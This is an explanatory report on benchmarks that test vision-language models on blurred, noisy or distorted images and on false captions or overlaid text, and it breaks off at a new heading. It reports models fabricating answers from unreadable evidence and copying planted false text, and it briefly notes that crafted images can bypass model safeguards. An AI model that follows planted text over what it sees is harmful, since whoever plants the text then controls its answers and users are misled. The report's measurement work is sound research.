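# Measuring the reliability of vision-language models under degraded images and corrupted evidence

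## What does it mean for a vision-language model to be reliable when its input is damaged?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph, chart or scanned form. Research papers also call VLMs large vision-language models (LVLMs), multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large multimodal models (LMMs). Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In most benchmarks, the images are sharp and the accompanying text is true.

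Images in real use are often more degraded than benchmark images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) lists low-light sensor noise, rain, fog, compression artefacts and motion blur among the ordinary causes, and notes that developers already build VLMs into driving systems, medical diagnostic support and document processing. The text around an image can also be wrong. For example, a program that extracts figures from papers may attach the wrong caption to a chart. A model is reliable under such damage if it still answers correctly when enough evidence survives and indicates when the evidence is gone.

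### From pixels to tokens

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) sums up their work as encoding, reasoning and decoding.

The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers then mix information between the vectors, so the vector for one piece of a bar in a chart also carries some information about the bar's surroundings. The connector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format that the language model uses for words. (A token is the unit a language model works on; in text it is a word or a piece of one.) The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as a single sequence, an arrangement that *LatentLens* (2026) describes formally. The model then writes its answer one text token at a time, at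 each step computing the probability of every possible next token given all the tokens before it.

The number of visual tokens varies between models. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, Google's open model family, turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 256 visual tokens. The model divides the image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide, then averages neighbouring patches down to a 16 × 16 grid, so each token represents a square 56 pixels wide. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses less. Its connector merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *VTCBench* (2025) gives a count of 784 tokens for the same image, so each token represents a square 32 pixels wide, which can still contain a small axis label.

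This design matters for damaged images because the language model never receives the pixels. If blur has removed the shapes of the letters before the encoder runs, no later step can recover them, and the model can only infer the word from the rest of the image or from what it learned in training. The generation step also does not check whether the visual tokens contain the answer. The model computes the next token in the same way for a blurred label as for a sharp one. It will write "The label is unreadable" only if training has made that response likely.

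Providers shrink large images before the model processes them, so a user who uploads a clean image may not know that the model receives a slightly degraded one. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, resizing can make text less legible, and Claude models outside the high-resolution tier receive a 3840 × 2160 pixel image at 1456 × 819. At that size, letters that were 20 pixels tall are less than 8 pixels tall. OpenAI documents similar resizing for GPT-6 Astra. At the "high" detail setting, the service reduces a square image from 2,048 pixels wide to 1,600.

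### Questions and scoring

A multiple-choice visual question consists of an image, a question, a list of options and the index of the correct one. Researchers determine which option a model chose in more than one way. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) converts the model's scores for the options into probabilities that sum to one and counts the most probable option as the answer. Saxena and colleagues let the model write a reply and then apply an answer extractor, a function that maps the reply to one of the options.

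Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly when the image and everything that comes with it are undamaged:

clean accuracy = correct answers on undamaged inputs ÷ number of questions

Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual perception and reasoning. Its clean accuracy was 88.4%, or 768 correct answers. The baseline for accuracy is above zero because random guessing gets about 25% on questions with four options and 10% on questions with ten.

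Open-ended questions have no option list, so each reply has to be graded. Human graders are slow, and many benchmarks use another language model as the "judge" instead. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciFigBench, a benchmark of 250 charts from scientific papers, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. When a question contains a false premise, the judge gives 1 point to an answer that rejects the premise, 0.5 to one that hedges and 0 to one that accepts it.

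Longer replies, such as full descriptions of a chart, need a finer scoring rule. The judge works through a checklist of N items, and a program converts the errors into a weighted penalty P. The score is 100 − 100P/(5N), with a minimum of zero. For example, a description with ten checklist items and a total penalty of 5 scores 90.

GPT-4o can make mistakes as a judge, so Oamen and colleagues also had people score a subset of the descriptions. The ranking of models by human scores correlated at 0.80 with the ranking by GPT-4o's scores. That is good agreement for eight models, but models next to each other in the table could still swap places. Because GPT-4o had also drafted the reasoning questions and their reference answers, the team checked its grading by repeating it with a second judge, Mistral Large 3.

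### One chart in four versions

One bar chart in SciFigBench compares how many factual errors several question-answering systems make on several datasets. The chart shows that a system called IRCoT QA makes 14 factual errors on a dataset called 2WikiMQA. Oamen and colleagues present the chart in its original form and in three damaged forms. The table pairs each form with a simple question; the false value of 20 in the last row is an illustration.

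| Version of the chart | Question | What the chart still shows | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How many errors does IRCoT QA make on 2WikiMQA? | Everything | 14 |
| Blur over the number on the bar | The same | The bar's height and the scale of the axis | About 14 |
| Blur over the label "2WikiMQA" | Which dataset do these bars describe? | The bars without their name | The label is unreadable |
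| Sharp chart, caption that gives 20 | How many errors does IRCoT QA make on 2WikiMQA? | Everything | 14 |

The two blurred charts are degraded inputs, meaning images whose quality has been lowered by blur, noise, compression, occlusion (covering part of the image) or low resolution. The chart with the false caption is an example of corrupted evidence, because its pixels are intact but the material around the image is wrong. Other examples are misleading words placed inside the picture and a false passage retrieved by a search step. An induced condition is any test condition in which the benchmark's makers have deliberately degraded the input or corrupted the evidence. The last three rows of the table are therefore induced conditions, and only the first row contributes to clean accuracy.

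Many papers use "corruption" for blur and noise, so their "corrupted image" is what this report calls a degraded input. From here on, "corrupted" refers to false or tampered evidence, except in the titles of papers.

A fair comparison changes one thing at a time. Saxena and colleagues damage only the image and keep the question and answer format fixed. Sui and colleagues also keep the question and the list of options fixed. If a team blurred a chart and also reworded the question, nobody could tell which change caused a wrong answer.

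### Degradation, misleading evidence and attacks

A false caption and blur from a shaking camera both differ from a third kind of damage, in which someone computes a change to the input to make a model fail. The classic statement of this difference is in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which predates modern VLMs. It is about image classifiers, programs that assign an image to one of a set of categories. Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its true label.

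Corruption robustness can be defined as the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over a set of common degradations c, such as fog, frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, where P(f(c(x)) = y) is the probability that classifier f gives the correct label y for the degraded image c(x). Ideally, the average weights each degradation by how often it occurs in practice. Adversarial robustness is the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all changes δ smaller than some limit b. Measuring corruption robustness uses the same degradations for every classifier, whereas measuring adversarial robustness requires searching for the change that hurts a particular classifier most, which may be invisible to a person.

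The two quantities can differ widely. A classifier that is right on 80% of images under fog, 70% under blur and 60% under noise has a corruption robustness of 70% with equal weights, but an attacker who can adjust every pixel might still push its accuracy close to zero. Even the worst result on a fixed list of degradations is a much weaker test than an attack, because nobody chose the list to make that classifier fail. Robustness benchmarks for VLMs mostly keep this distinction. Saxena and colleagues treat attacks as a separate line of work, in which researchers have shown, for instance, that a crafted image can make a multimodal model bypass its safeguards.

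Misleading evidence, such as a false caption, can be an accident of document processing or a deliberate attempt to deceive. Oamen and colleagues list their false captions under "adversarial" conditions because the claims are plausible on purpose, but they gave every model the same captions and did not optimise the wording against any of them. The useful test is whether the damage depends on the model under attack. This report therefore covers false captions along with blur, noise and other non-adversarial degradation, and excludes perturbations optimised against a model. A good score on blurred or miscaptioned charts is no evidence of safety against those perturbations.

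Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, also name distribution shift as a dimension of robustness. It occurs when images are very unlike those a model was trained on. This problem differs from image damage, since a model can fail on a sharp, undamaged photograph of an unfamiliar object.

### When to answer and when to abstain

A reliable model should give the blurred number in the chart but say that it cannot read the blurred dataset label. A reader can recover the number by following the top of the bar across to the axis, so refusing to give it would be needlessly cautious. Nothing else in the chart reveals the dataset's name, so any specific name would be a guess.

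Oamen and colleagues build their benchmark around this distinction. Evidence is recoverable if a damaged element can be inferred from its surroundings, and they call this ability "inductance". Evidence is unrecoverable if the surroundings do not settle what the element was. The right response is then to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is missing or unreadable. They call this "admittance". The opposite failure is fabrication, which means giving a specific answer that the available evidence does not support. They use "resistance" for rejecting a false caption or premise and relying on the image instead.

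Deciding which evidence is recoverable takes human work. The team located text elements in each chart with optical character recognition, had GPT-4o rank them as candidates for blurring, and then had people review the choices, which took about 100 hours. The scores come from 228 charts with an unrecoverable element and 215 with a recoverable one.

Recoverability also depends on the question as much as on the image. A model should still be able to say which bar in the chart is tallest when the label "2WikiMQA" is blurred. The strength of the damage matters too. If the blur is slight, the letters may still be legible, and the model should read them. When a benchmark applies blur or noise to the whole image at several set strengths, or severities, the answer becomes unrecoverable at a different severity for each question. Unless someone has checked each item, a wrong answer at high severity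 could mean either that the model failed to use evidence a person could still see or that no evidence was left to use.

Clean accuracy bears on neither behaviour. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly on clean charts. Under blur that leaves the evidence recoverable, one still answers 81 correctly and the other 45. Their clean scores are identical, and no amount of extra precision in those scores would separate the models, because the test never included the condition in which they differ. (Dividing the damaged score by the clean one gives a first version of the resistance rate, 0.9 for one model and 0.5 for the other.)

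Clean benchmarks reveal even less about abstention, because every question can be answered from the input and declining is never right. The scoring also rewards guessing. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will match or beat an otherwise identical model that sometimes abstains. In SciFigBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored similarly for their descriptions of the original charts (91.6 and 90.2), but behaved in nearly opposite ways when asked about labels they could not read.

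Adding damaged images while keeping the same scoring rule solves only part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues had models caption degraded images and measured how closely each caption matched the original, undamaged picture. MiniGPT v2 came last in their image-to-text ranking, which they attributed to its tendency to avoid captioning degraded images. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, but others probably were not, because the model also scored poorly under light degradation, where much of the picture should have survived. The similarity score counts both kinds of refusal as failures. To tell them apart, a benchmark has to record, for each question, whether the damaged image still contained the evidence needed to answer it.

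## How do benchmarks degrade images, and does a worse-looking image make a harder question?

Most benchmarks that degrade images follow a method from 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 software filters separately to each of the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The filters belong to four families: noise, blur, weather (such as synthetic snow and fog) and digital damage (such as JPEG compression). Each filter has five severities, so the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 degraded versions of each photograph. Its summary score, mean corruption error, compares a classifier's errors on these images with those of an older classifier.

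The severity numbers rest on the assumption that inputs become harder as the visible damage increases, which Saxena and colleagues call severity monotonicity. For one filter on one photograph, this is close to common sense, because more noise leaves less of the original picture. Severity is much less obviously comparable across filters, because nothing in the design makes fog at level 3 and blur at level 3 equally damaging. An image that looks worse to a person is also not guaranteed to be harder for a model.

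### From classifiers to multimodal models

Zhang, Pang and colleagues applied the same method to multimodal models in 2024 with MMCBench, the benchmark in which MiniGPT v2 ranked last because it avoided writing captions. MMCBench covers 29 kinds of damage, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who built a larger benchmark, *R-Bench*, later that year.

Li and colleagues argue that a robustness test needs every image in two versions, a clean reference and a degraded copy. With degraded images alone, a strong model can lose much of its ability and still outscore a weak one, so nobody notices the loss. Comparing a model's two outputs with each other doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that makes the same mistake on both images gets full marks for consistency. (They direct this complaint at MMCBench, where it applies only in part, since MMCBench compares captions with the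 original picture.) Their remedy multiplies two scores:

relative robustness = score of the clean answer against the true answer × agreement between the clean answer and the degraded answer

In their example, a photograph shows clear weather. The model's answer for the clean image, "sunny", scores 0.8. Its answer for the degraded image, "rainy", scores 0.4 for agreement with "sunny". The product of the two scores is 0.32. Computing either score requires the reference image.

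R-Bench has 33 kinds of damage at three levels. The damage occurs at the stages an image goes through before it reaches the model, from the scene through the lens, the sensor, compression and transmission. For damage at the scene and the lens, the team changed the real conditions instead of applying a filter, which matters when results have to carry over to practice.

The levels are based on human perception. At the low level, a person can barely tell that the image differs from its reference. At the middle level, the difference is obvious but doesn't affect what the person understands. At the high level, the degradation is bad enough to mislead people, for instance into miscounting the figures in a scene. The team also had five people answer the questions and averaged their scores after discarding the highest and lowest.

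The human scores do not fit those definitions well. People averaged 0.671 at the low level, 0.670 at the middle level and 0.672 at the high level, so the damage that should have misled them had no measurable effect. This may be partly because the participants first studied examples of all 33 kinds of damage, and the team excluded anyone who could not make sense of the degraded images. GPT-4o, the best of the 20 models, fell from 0.644 at the low level to 0.604 at the high level.

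People and GPT-4o also did worse on different kinds of damage. People scored higher on images with colour and brightness errors from decoding (0.708) than on images damaged by compression and similar encoding steps (0.663), while GPT-4o scored lower on the decoding errors (0.620) than on the encoding damage (0.656). Q-Align, an automatic measure of image quality, gave the images with decoding errors an average of 3.48 out of 5 and those with encoding damage 2.40, so GPT-4o did worse on the better-looking images. The two groups contain different questions, but harder questions are an unlikely explanation because people found the decoding group easier. Chance is more likely, because each group has only about 225 questions if the kinds of damage are evenly spread, and GPT-4o's two scores are less than four percentage points apart.

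The same problem affects comparisons between levels. Each level has its own questions, about 165 of them multiple-choice. Google's Gemini Flash scored 67.1% on the multiple-choice questions at the middle level and 70.7% at the high level, but that difference amounts to six questions and doesn't show that more damage helped.

### The design of VLM-RobustBench

VLM-RobustBench tests models on the same questions under each kind and strength of image damage. Saxena and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, with results for 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The detailed figures below come from their earlier preprint, which tested 11 open-weight models and averaged over nine of them. The main results are the same in both versions.

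The benchmark has 49 types of image change, 42 of which come in low, middle and high severity. The other seven, such as flipping the picture or inverting its colours, are either on or off. That makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 degraded settings. Each model also answers every question with the clean image and with no image, so it goes through the full set 135 times. The changes cover the ImageNet-C families and add text overlays, watermarks, borders and many changes of geometry and resolution.

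The questions come from two existing benchmarks. MMBench questions are mainly about what is visible in a picture. MMMU-Pro has professional-level, ten-option questions from 30 subjects, and models lose far less accuracy on it than on MMBench when the image is missing. To make 135 runs practical, the team sampled 20% of each benchmark (869 of 4,329 questions from MMBench and 532 of 2,658 from MMMU-Pro) while preserving the mix of categories. They prompted models to answer with only the letter of the correct option and fixed the random seeds so that every model received the same noise pattern on the same image.

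### Which damage costs the most

The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the degraded images, in percentage points. One MMBench question is worth about 0.12 points here, so a model that drops 8 points answers about 70 fewer questions correctly. The table gives average drops on MMBench for the three Qwen3-VL models and the three InternVL3.5 models.

| Damage | Qwen3-VL, low | Middle | High | InternVL3.5, low | Middle | High |
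|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the image) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion (warping, as on a rubber sheet) | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur (streaks outward from the centre) | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur (nearby pixels scrambled, then smoothed) | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in low light) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
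| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Heavy JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 20 out of 100, lowers both families' accuracy by less than a point, while the mildest glass blur lowers it by 7 and 10 points. Across all nine models, mild glass blur lowers accuracy by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, which is more than most of the other degradations do at full strength.

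Some changes that destroy no detail also lower scores substantially. Turning the picture upside down lowers MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded types cause at high severity. Inverting the colours lowers scores by 10.1 points, and mirroring the picture lowers them by 6.9.

These three results need a large caveat because the answer key stays the same when the picture changes. Mirroring a picture can change the correct answer to a question about what stands to the left of a lamp, and inverting the colours can change the answer to a question about the colour of a car. A model that describes the altered picture accurately is then marked wrong, so some of the drop comes from the benchmark rather than from the models. That would also fit the much smaller drop from inversion on MMMU-Pro (1.4 points), where fewer answers should depend on colour.

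Saxena and colleagues conclude that current VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect that the problem arises in the encoder's patches. Glass blur and warping rearrange the pixels within a patch, and the resulting vectors may not match anything the model learned to interpret. Dimming or compressing an image mostly leaves the arrangement intact. The hypothesis is reasonable, but none of their experiments isolates the mechanism. Degradation may affect text in a similar way. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, warn that it can cause both misread characters and structural distortions.

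The contrast between spatial damage and noise is also less clear than that phrase implies. Strong shot noise lowers scores by 5.1 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 5.6 for the Molmo2 models, but by 12.4 for InternVL3.5 and 12.9 for Gemma 3. Strong noise hurts those last two families more than mild glass blur does.

The upsampling result is suspicious. Gemma 3 loses 32.1 points when images are enlarged at high severity, but only 8.8 when they are shrunk to 15% of their size, even though shrinking destroys detail and enlarging should not. Gemma 3 has a fixed input size, so it would have to shrink the enlarged image again before encoding it, and the result should look much like the original. Saxena and colleagues attribute the drop to artefacts from interpolation, the step that fills in the new pixels. Another possibility is that the filter crops the enlarged image back to its original size,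 which at a factor of six would remove most of the scene. The answer would then often be missing from the image, and the largest drop in the benchmark would be weak evidence of fragility. The paper specifies the filter only by its scale factors (1.5, 3 and 6) and the word "interpolation".

### Worst cases and severe failures

An average over 133 settings can hide a few very large drops, so Saxena and colleagues report two further figures for each model. One is the worst-case drop, the largest absolute drop in any setting. On MMBench it ranges from 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B to 33.9 for Molmo2-8B, and high-severity upsampling causes it in all nine models. Given the doubts about that filter, the second-worst setting may be more informative. For every model this is high-severity elastic distortion, with drops between 23 and 29 points.

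The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy:

severe-failure rate = settings with a drop above 0.1 × clean accuracy ÷ 133

InternVL3.5-4B has a clean accuracy of 86.3%, so any drop above 8.6 points counts as severe. It has severe drops in 13 settings, or 9.8%, the highest rate on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-4B has five, or 3.8%. At low severity, 37 of the 42 graded types lower its accuracy by no more than one point. Accuracy would therefore barely change in an application whose images had only those types of mild damage, but it could fall by 7 points if the camera produced something like glass blur.

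Severe-failure rates are hard to compare across benchmarks because the threshold is relative to clean accuracy. Gemma 3 has a rate of 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, although its worst-case drop is far smaller on MMMU-Pro (9.9 points against 32.1). Its clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro is 33.0%, so a loss of just over 3.3 points counts as severe.

### How well severity predicts difficulty

Saxena and colleagues call visual severity a weak predictor of difficulty. This holds across types of damage, as the comparison between JPEG compression and glass blur shows, but within a single type their figures support only a weaker version of that claim.

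They checked every combination of model and graded type for a reversal, meaning a larger drop at low than at middle severity, or at middle than at high. Reversals appear in 30.2% of the combinations on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Both rates are below the roughly 83% expected if the severity labels were shuffled at random, since only one of the six possible orders of three unequal drops rises throughout. The average rank correlation between severity and drop, where 1 means that the drop always rises with severity and 0 means no relation, is 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

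Many of the reversals are probably tiny, because the check counts any difference, even a single question, and most drops on MMMU-Pro are small. Saxena and colleagues argue that the reversals reflect true model behaviour, because fixed seeds make each run repeatable. But a repeatable result can still depend on which questions the team sampled, and a different 20% of MMMU-Pro might reverse the order of two nearly equal drops.

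Large failures become more common as severity increases. Nine models and 42 types of degradation give 378 combinations at each severity level. On MMBench, the score drops by more than 10 points in two of these combinations at low severity, nine at middle severity and 38 at high severity.

Glass blur is the clearest exception, since its effect shrinks as severity rises in both families in the table. In the settings, only the width of the smoothing changes with severity (0.5, 0.9 and 1.3), which may explain this. If the scrambling of pixels stays constant, heavier smoothing may average out the scrambled pixels that disrupt the encoder. The high-severity image would then look blurrier to a person but be easier for the model. This mismatch would come from one unusual filter, not from a general tendency of VLMs to do better on worse images.

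The benchmark cannot show how these images look to people. Saxena and colleagues describe their severity levels as visually ordered, but they report no human ratings, and a label such as "low" reflects a parameter the team chose. Their results show that filter settings predict accuracy poorly across filter types. Showing the same for perceived quality would require comparing human ratings of the degraded images with the drops in accuracy. R-Bench comes closer because it includes human answers and perceptual levels, but it has only five participants and doesn't test each question at every level.

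### The smallest difference a model notices

Another way to compare models with people is to measure how much an image must change before each detects the change. In human vision, this threshold is called the just-noticeable difference, and engineers use it to decide how far they can compress a picture without visible loss. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines the same threshold for models.

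The procedure starts with an original image and a series of copies with steadily increasing damage. The model sees the original with the first copy and has to say whether there is a noticeable difference. If it answers no, it sees the original with the second copy, and so on. The threshold is the first level at which the model answers yes and passes two checks. A separate language model verifies that the model's explanation agrees with its yes, and the model must also answer yes for the next two copies, so that one stray reply doesn't count. The copy at the threshold then becomes the new reference, and the search continues for the next noticeable difference. Averaging the first threshold over many images gives a score for one model and one type of damage. The full dataset has 21,598 reference images and about 489,000 altered ones, and 12 people judged it for comparison.

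In a pilot study, 16 open-weight models often missed contrast changes that people could see. Chen and colleagues altered the contrast of 50 photographs in 50 steps. People first noticed a change at about level 6, and starting from an image at level 30, they needed only about two more levels to see a difference. When the models compared images at levels 30 and 40, a gap about five times as large, they reported a difference in only 17% of cases on average. Most of the smallest models almost never reported one.

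Qwen2.5-VL-3B was an exception, reporting a difference in an average of 89% of all comparisons. Chen and colleagues interpret this as extremely high sensitivity. However, the model also reported a difference in 75% of comparisons between the original and level 5, where people saw none. It may have sharper vision than people, or it may just tend to answer yes. Testing it on pairs of identical images would distinguish between these explanations, because a model with sharp vision would answer no.

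A model with a low threshold is not necessarily robust to image damage, and Chen and colleagues warn that high sensitivity may reduce robustness. Their test question is about the difference between two images, whereas the questions in a benchmark such as VLM-RobustBench are about the content of one. A model can detect that a chart is blurred and still read it correctly, or report no difference between two charts and then give a different answer for each.

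The same limit applies to tests that ask a model to identify the damage. Goyal's *DistortBench* contains 13,500 four-choice questions about the type and severity of distortions in an image, with no clean version for comparison. For 25 of its 27 distortion types, the five severities come from KADID-10k, an image collection with human quality ratings, so they have a firmer link to perceived quality than the settings in VLM-RobustBench. A model that does well on these questions could warn a user that a photograph is badly compressed, but the questions don't measure whether the compression would change the model's answer about the photograph.

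## How do benchmarks corrupt the evidence, and how often do models follow it?

Benchmark designers can corrupt the evidence in one of three places: the scene in front of the camera, text laid over the image, or the passages and pictures that a search step supplies with the question. The right response depends on which of these is corrupted. When text on the screen contradicts a video, the model should rely on the video. But if the question is about a fact that the picture cannot show, such as the year a building opened, and the retrieved passages don't contain it, the model should usually decline to answer.

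### Misleading scenes

A photograph can mislead even when everything in it is real. A mirror can seem to double the objects in a room, and stools can look like mushrooms. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses such scenes in a benchmark of 624 image pairs. The two images in a pair show nearly the same content and come with the same four-option question, but one contains a misleading cue that fits at least one wrong option. Each image has its own answer key, which avoids the problem that mirrored pictures caused in VLM-RobustBench.

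The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the 18 models and of people, first on the normal images and then on the misleading ones.

| Category | What misleads | GPT-5-Chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | One object looks like another | 83.8 → 70.5 | 90.5 → 67.6 | 89.5 → 66.7 | 100 → 98.1 |
| Representation | A picture of an object passes for the object | 84.1 → 70.1 | 79.4 → 64.5 | 82.2 → 50.5 | 100 → 98.4 |
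| Material | Texture or gloss suggests the wrong material | 84.5 → 59.2 | 81.0 → 66.0 | 77.7 → 45.6 | 99.0 → 97.1 |
| Mirror | A reflection passes for a real object | 85.6 → 70.2 | 86.5 → 54.8 | 88.5 → 23.1 | 100 → 98.1 |
| Occlusion | Something hides part of the object | 69.5 → 51.4 | 78.1 → 65.7 | 70.5 → 29.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Illusion | Perspective, light or arrangement deceives | 90.0 → 61.0 | 91.0 → 58.0 | 87.0 → 47.0 | 100 → 98.0 |

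All 18 models lose accuracy on misleading images in every category. Each category has about 100 pairs, so GPT-5-Chat's fall from 90.0% to 61.0% in the visual illusion category means about 29 more wrong answers. Over all the misleading images, GPT-5-Chat scored 63.8%, the best of any model, while people scored 98.2%. The paper's MVI-Sensitivity metric expresses each drop as a share of accuracy on normal images. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

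The size of the drops depends partly on how the team chose the questions. They ran two small models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and randomly discarded some of the pairs that both models answered correctly on both images, which cut the set from 789 pairs to 624. InternVL3-2B drops by about 36 percentage points on the remaining pairs, but would drop by about 29 if the 165 discarded pairs were included. The filter has a similar effect on any model that also answers the discarded pairs correctly, so the drops are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a misleading scene causes an error in practice.

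About three quarters of the normal images are edited, typically to remove the misleading cue, while four fifths of the misleading images are natural photographs. Removing a reflection, for example, leaves fewer objects in the picture, so a model may do better on the normal image partly because it is simpler.

To test whether the models fail at seeing or at reasoning, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a detailed description of each image written by GPT-4.1. Its accuracy on misleading images rose from 46.0% to 53.9%, while descriptions it wrote itself made no difference. They conclude that better perception helps. However, GPT-4.1's descriptions include its own interpretation of the scene, and GPT-4.1 scored 62.8% on these images, so the smaller model may have copied a better answer from the text. Copying in this way would do harm if the text were false.

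Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 11 points with its thinking mode on, while SAIL-VL2-8B lost about one. In one of the paper's examples, a SAIL-VL model correctly answered that a girl was holding six balloons when it responded directly. In thinking mode, it counted the five colours in a description of the balloons and answered five.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 23.1% on the mirror images, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The model may have been guessing, or it may have usually chosen the option that fits the reflection. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations because all three wrong options count the same.

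### False text over the image

In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) recorded which wrong option each model chose. They took video clips with four-option questions from three existing collections and laid a false sentence over every frame. In one clip, a person ties a horse to a green pole and then opens a black case. The false sentence, that the person cleans the stable, matches one of the wrong options. The benchmark, VisualTextTrap, has 6,057 samples, including clips with true text or no added text.

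The team graded each false sentence from 1 to 5 by how strongly it conflicts with the video. A level 1 sentence is about a side detail and does not rule out the correct answer. A level 2 sentence assigns an action or state to the wrong person or object, and a level 3 sentence gives the right object a wrong property, such as its colour. A level 4 sentence is incompatible with the correct answer ("on the floor" instead of "on the table"), and a level 5 sentence reverses it ("left" instead of "right"). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences, and human reviewers checked the grades.

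The next table gives the share of answers that matched the false text, in per cent, for each source of clips.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4 | 13.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.1 | 55.6 | 73.2 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 62.5 | 57.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 71.4 | 58.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.1 | 61.7 | 87.9 |

Choosing options at random would match the false text 25% of the time. All four open-weight models matched it more than half the time on every source, and the largest Qwen3-VL model matched it only somewhat less often than the smallest. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely matched it except on TemporalBench.

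These percentages are only approximate, because some figures in the paper contradict each other. For Qwen3-VL-235B on LLaVA-Video clips, the paper reports that 50.2% of answers under false text were correct and that 60.1% matched the false text. No answer can be both, and the two figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot describe the same set of questions. An appendix also gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy under false text on VideoMME as 7.1%, while the main results give 28.4%. The large gap between Gemini and the open-weight models is probably real, since it appears on all three sources, but differences of a few points mean little.

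It is less clear whether stronger conflicts mislead models more. For the three larger open-weight models on VideoMME, the share of errors that matched the false text was about 40% higher, in relative terms, with strong conflicts than with weak ones. On TemporalBench, it was less than 3% higher. For Gemini on LLaVA-Video clips, it was 32% lower, as one would hope, since a blatant contradiction should be easier to notice. The test design may explain part of the rise on VideoMME, because a weak conflict about a side detail gives the model less of an answer to copy.

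Training can considerably reduce how often models follow false on-screen text. Qi and colleagues built a system on Qwen3-VL-8B that processes on-screen text and the scene separately and compares the two. On LLaVA-Video clips, the share of answers matching the false text fell from 71.1% to 8.7%. The training clips also came from LLaVA-Video, though, and the share fell less on the other two sources, from 61.7% to 39.8% and from 87.9% to 47.3%.

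### Copied errors and random errors

The paper has two measures of how far a model adopts the false text:

share of outputs that copy = answers matching the false text ÷ all answers

share of errors that copy = answers matching the false text ÷ wrong answers

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly when given false text. The first model's 40 errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, so about 13 of them match the text. Of the second model's 40 errors, 38 match. Their accuracy is the same, but about 13% of the first model's answers match the false text, compared with 38% of the second's. As a share of errors, the figures are 33% and 95%.

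A random error shows only that the model could not work out the answer, whereas a copied error means that the false text in effect determined the answer. A faulty caption extractor can therefore pass its mistakes through the model, and someone who wants to deceive can use false text to control the model's output. Copied errors are also harder to catch. A majority vote among several models helps when their errors differ, but models that read the same false text tend to make the same mistake. Checking the answer against the text won't reveal the error either, because the two agree.

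With four options, a third of purely random errors would match the false text by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported share is 33.5% on LLaVA-Video clips and 28.7% on VideoMME, so its errors there look like ordinary ones. The share for the open-weight models ranges from 60% to 84%. (The contradictions in the paper affect this measure too, since its values don't match what the accuracy and copying figures imply.)

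Even a high share doesn't prove that the text caused the errors, because models might have favored the false option anyway. Comparing answers to each question with and without the text gives better evidence of influence than either share. Qi and colleagues did this by measuring how the probability of each option changed when the false text appeared. For the great majority of questions, the false option became more probable and the correct one less so. In some cases, nearly all of the probability moved from the correct option to the false one.

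A model's answer may also match false text because of common knowledge. For example, if a photograph shows a dog with five legs and the caption says it has four, a model that answers "four" may have copied the caption or relied on what it learned about dogs in training. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) describes a test that keeps the image and question fixed while the accompanying text is absent, true or false. If the model already answers "four" without a caption, the caption did not cause that answer. The test also counts how often the model adopts false text separately from how often doing so makes its answer wrong about the image.

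### Retrieved passages that do not help

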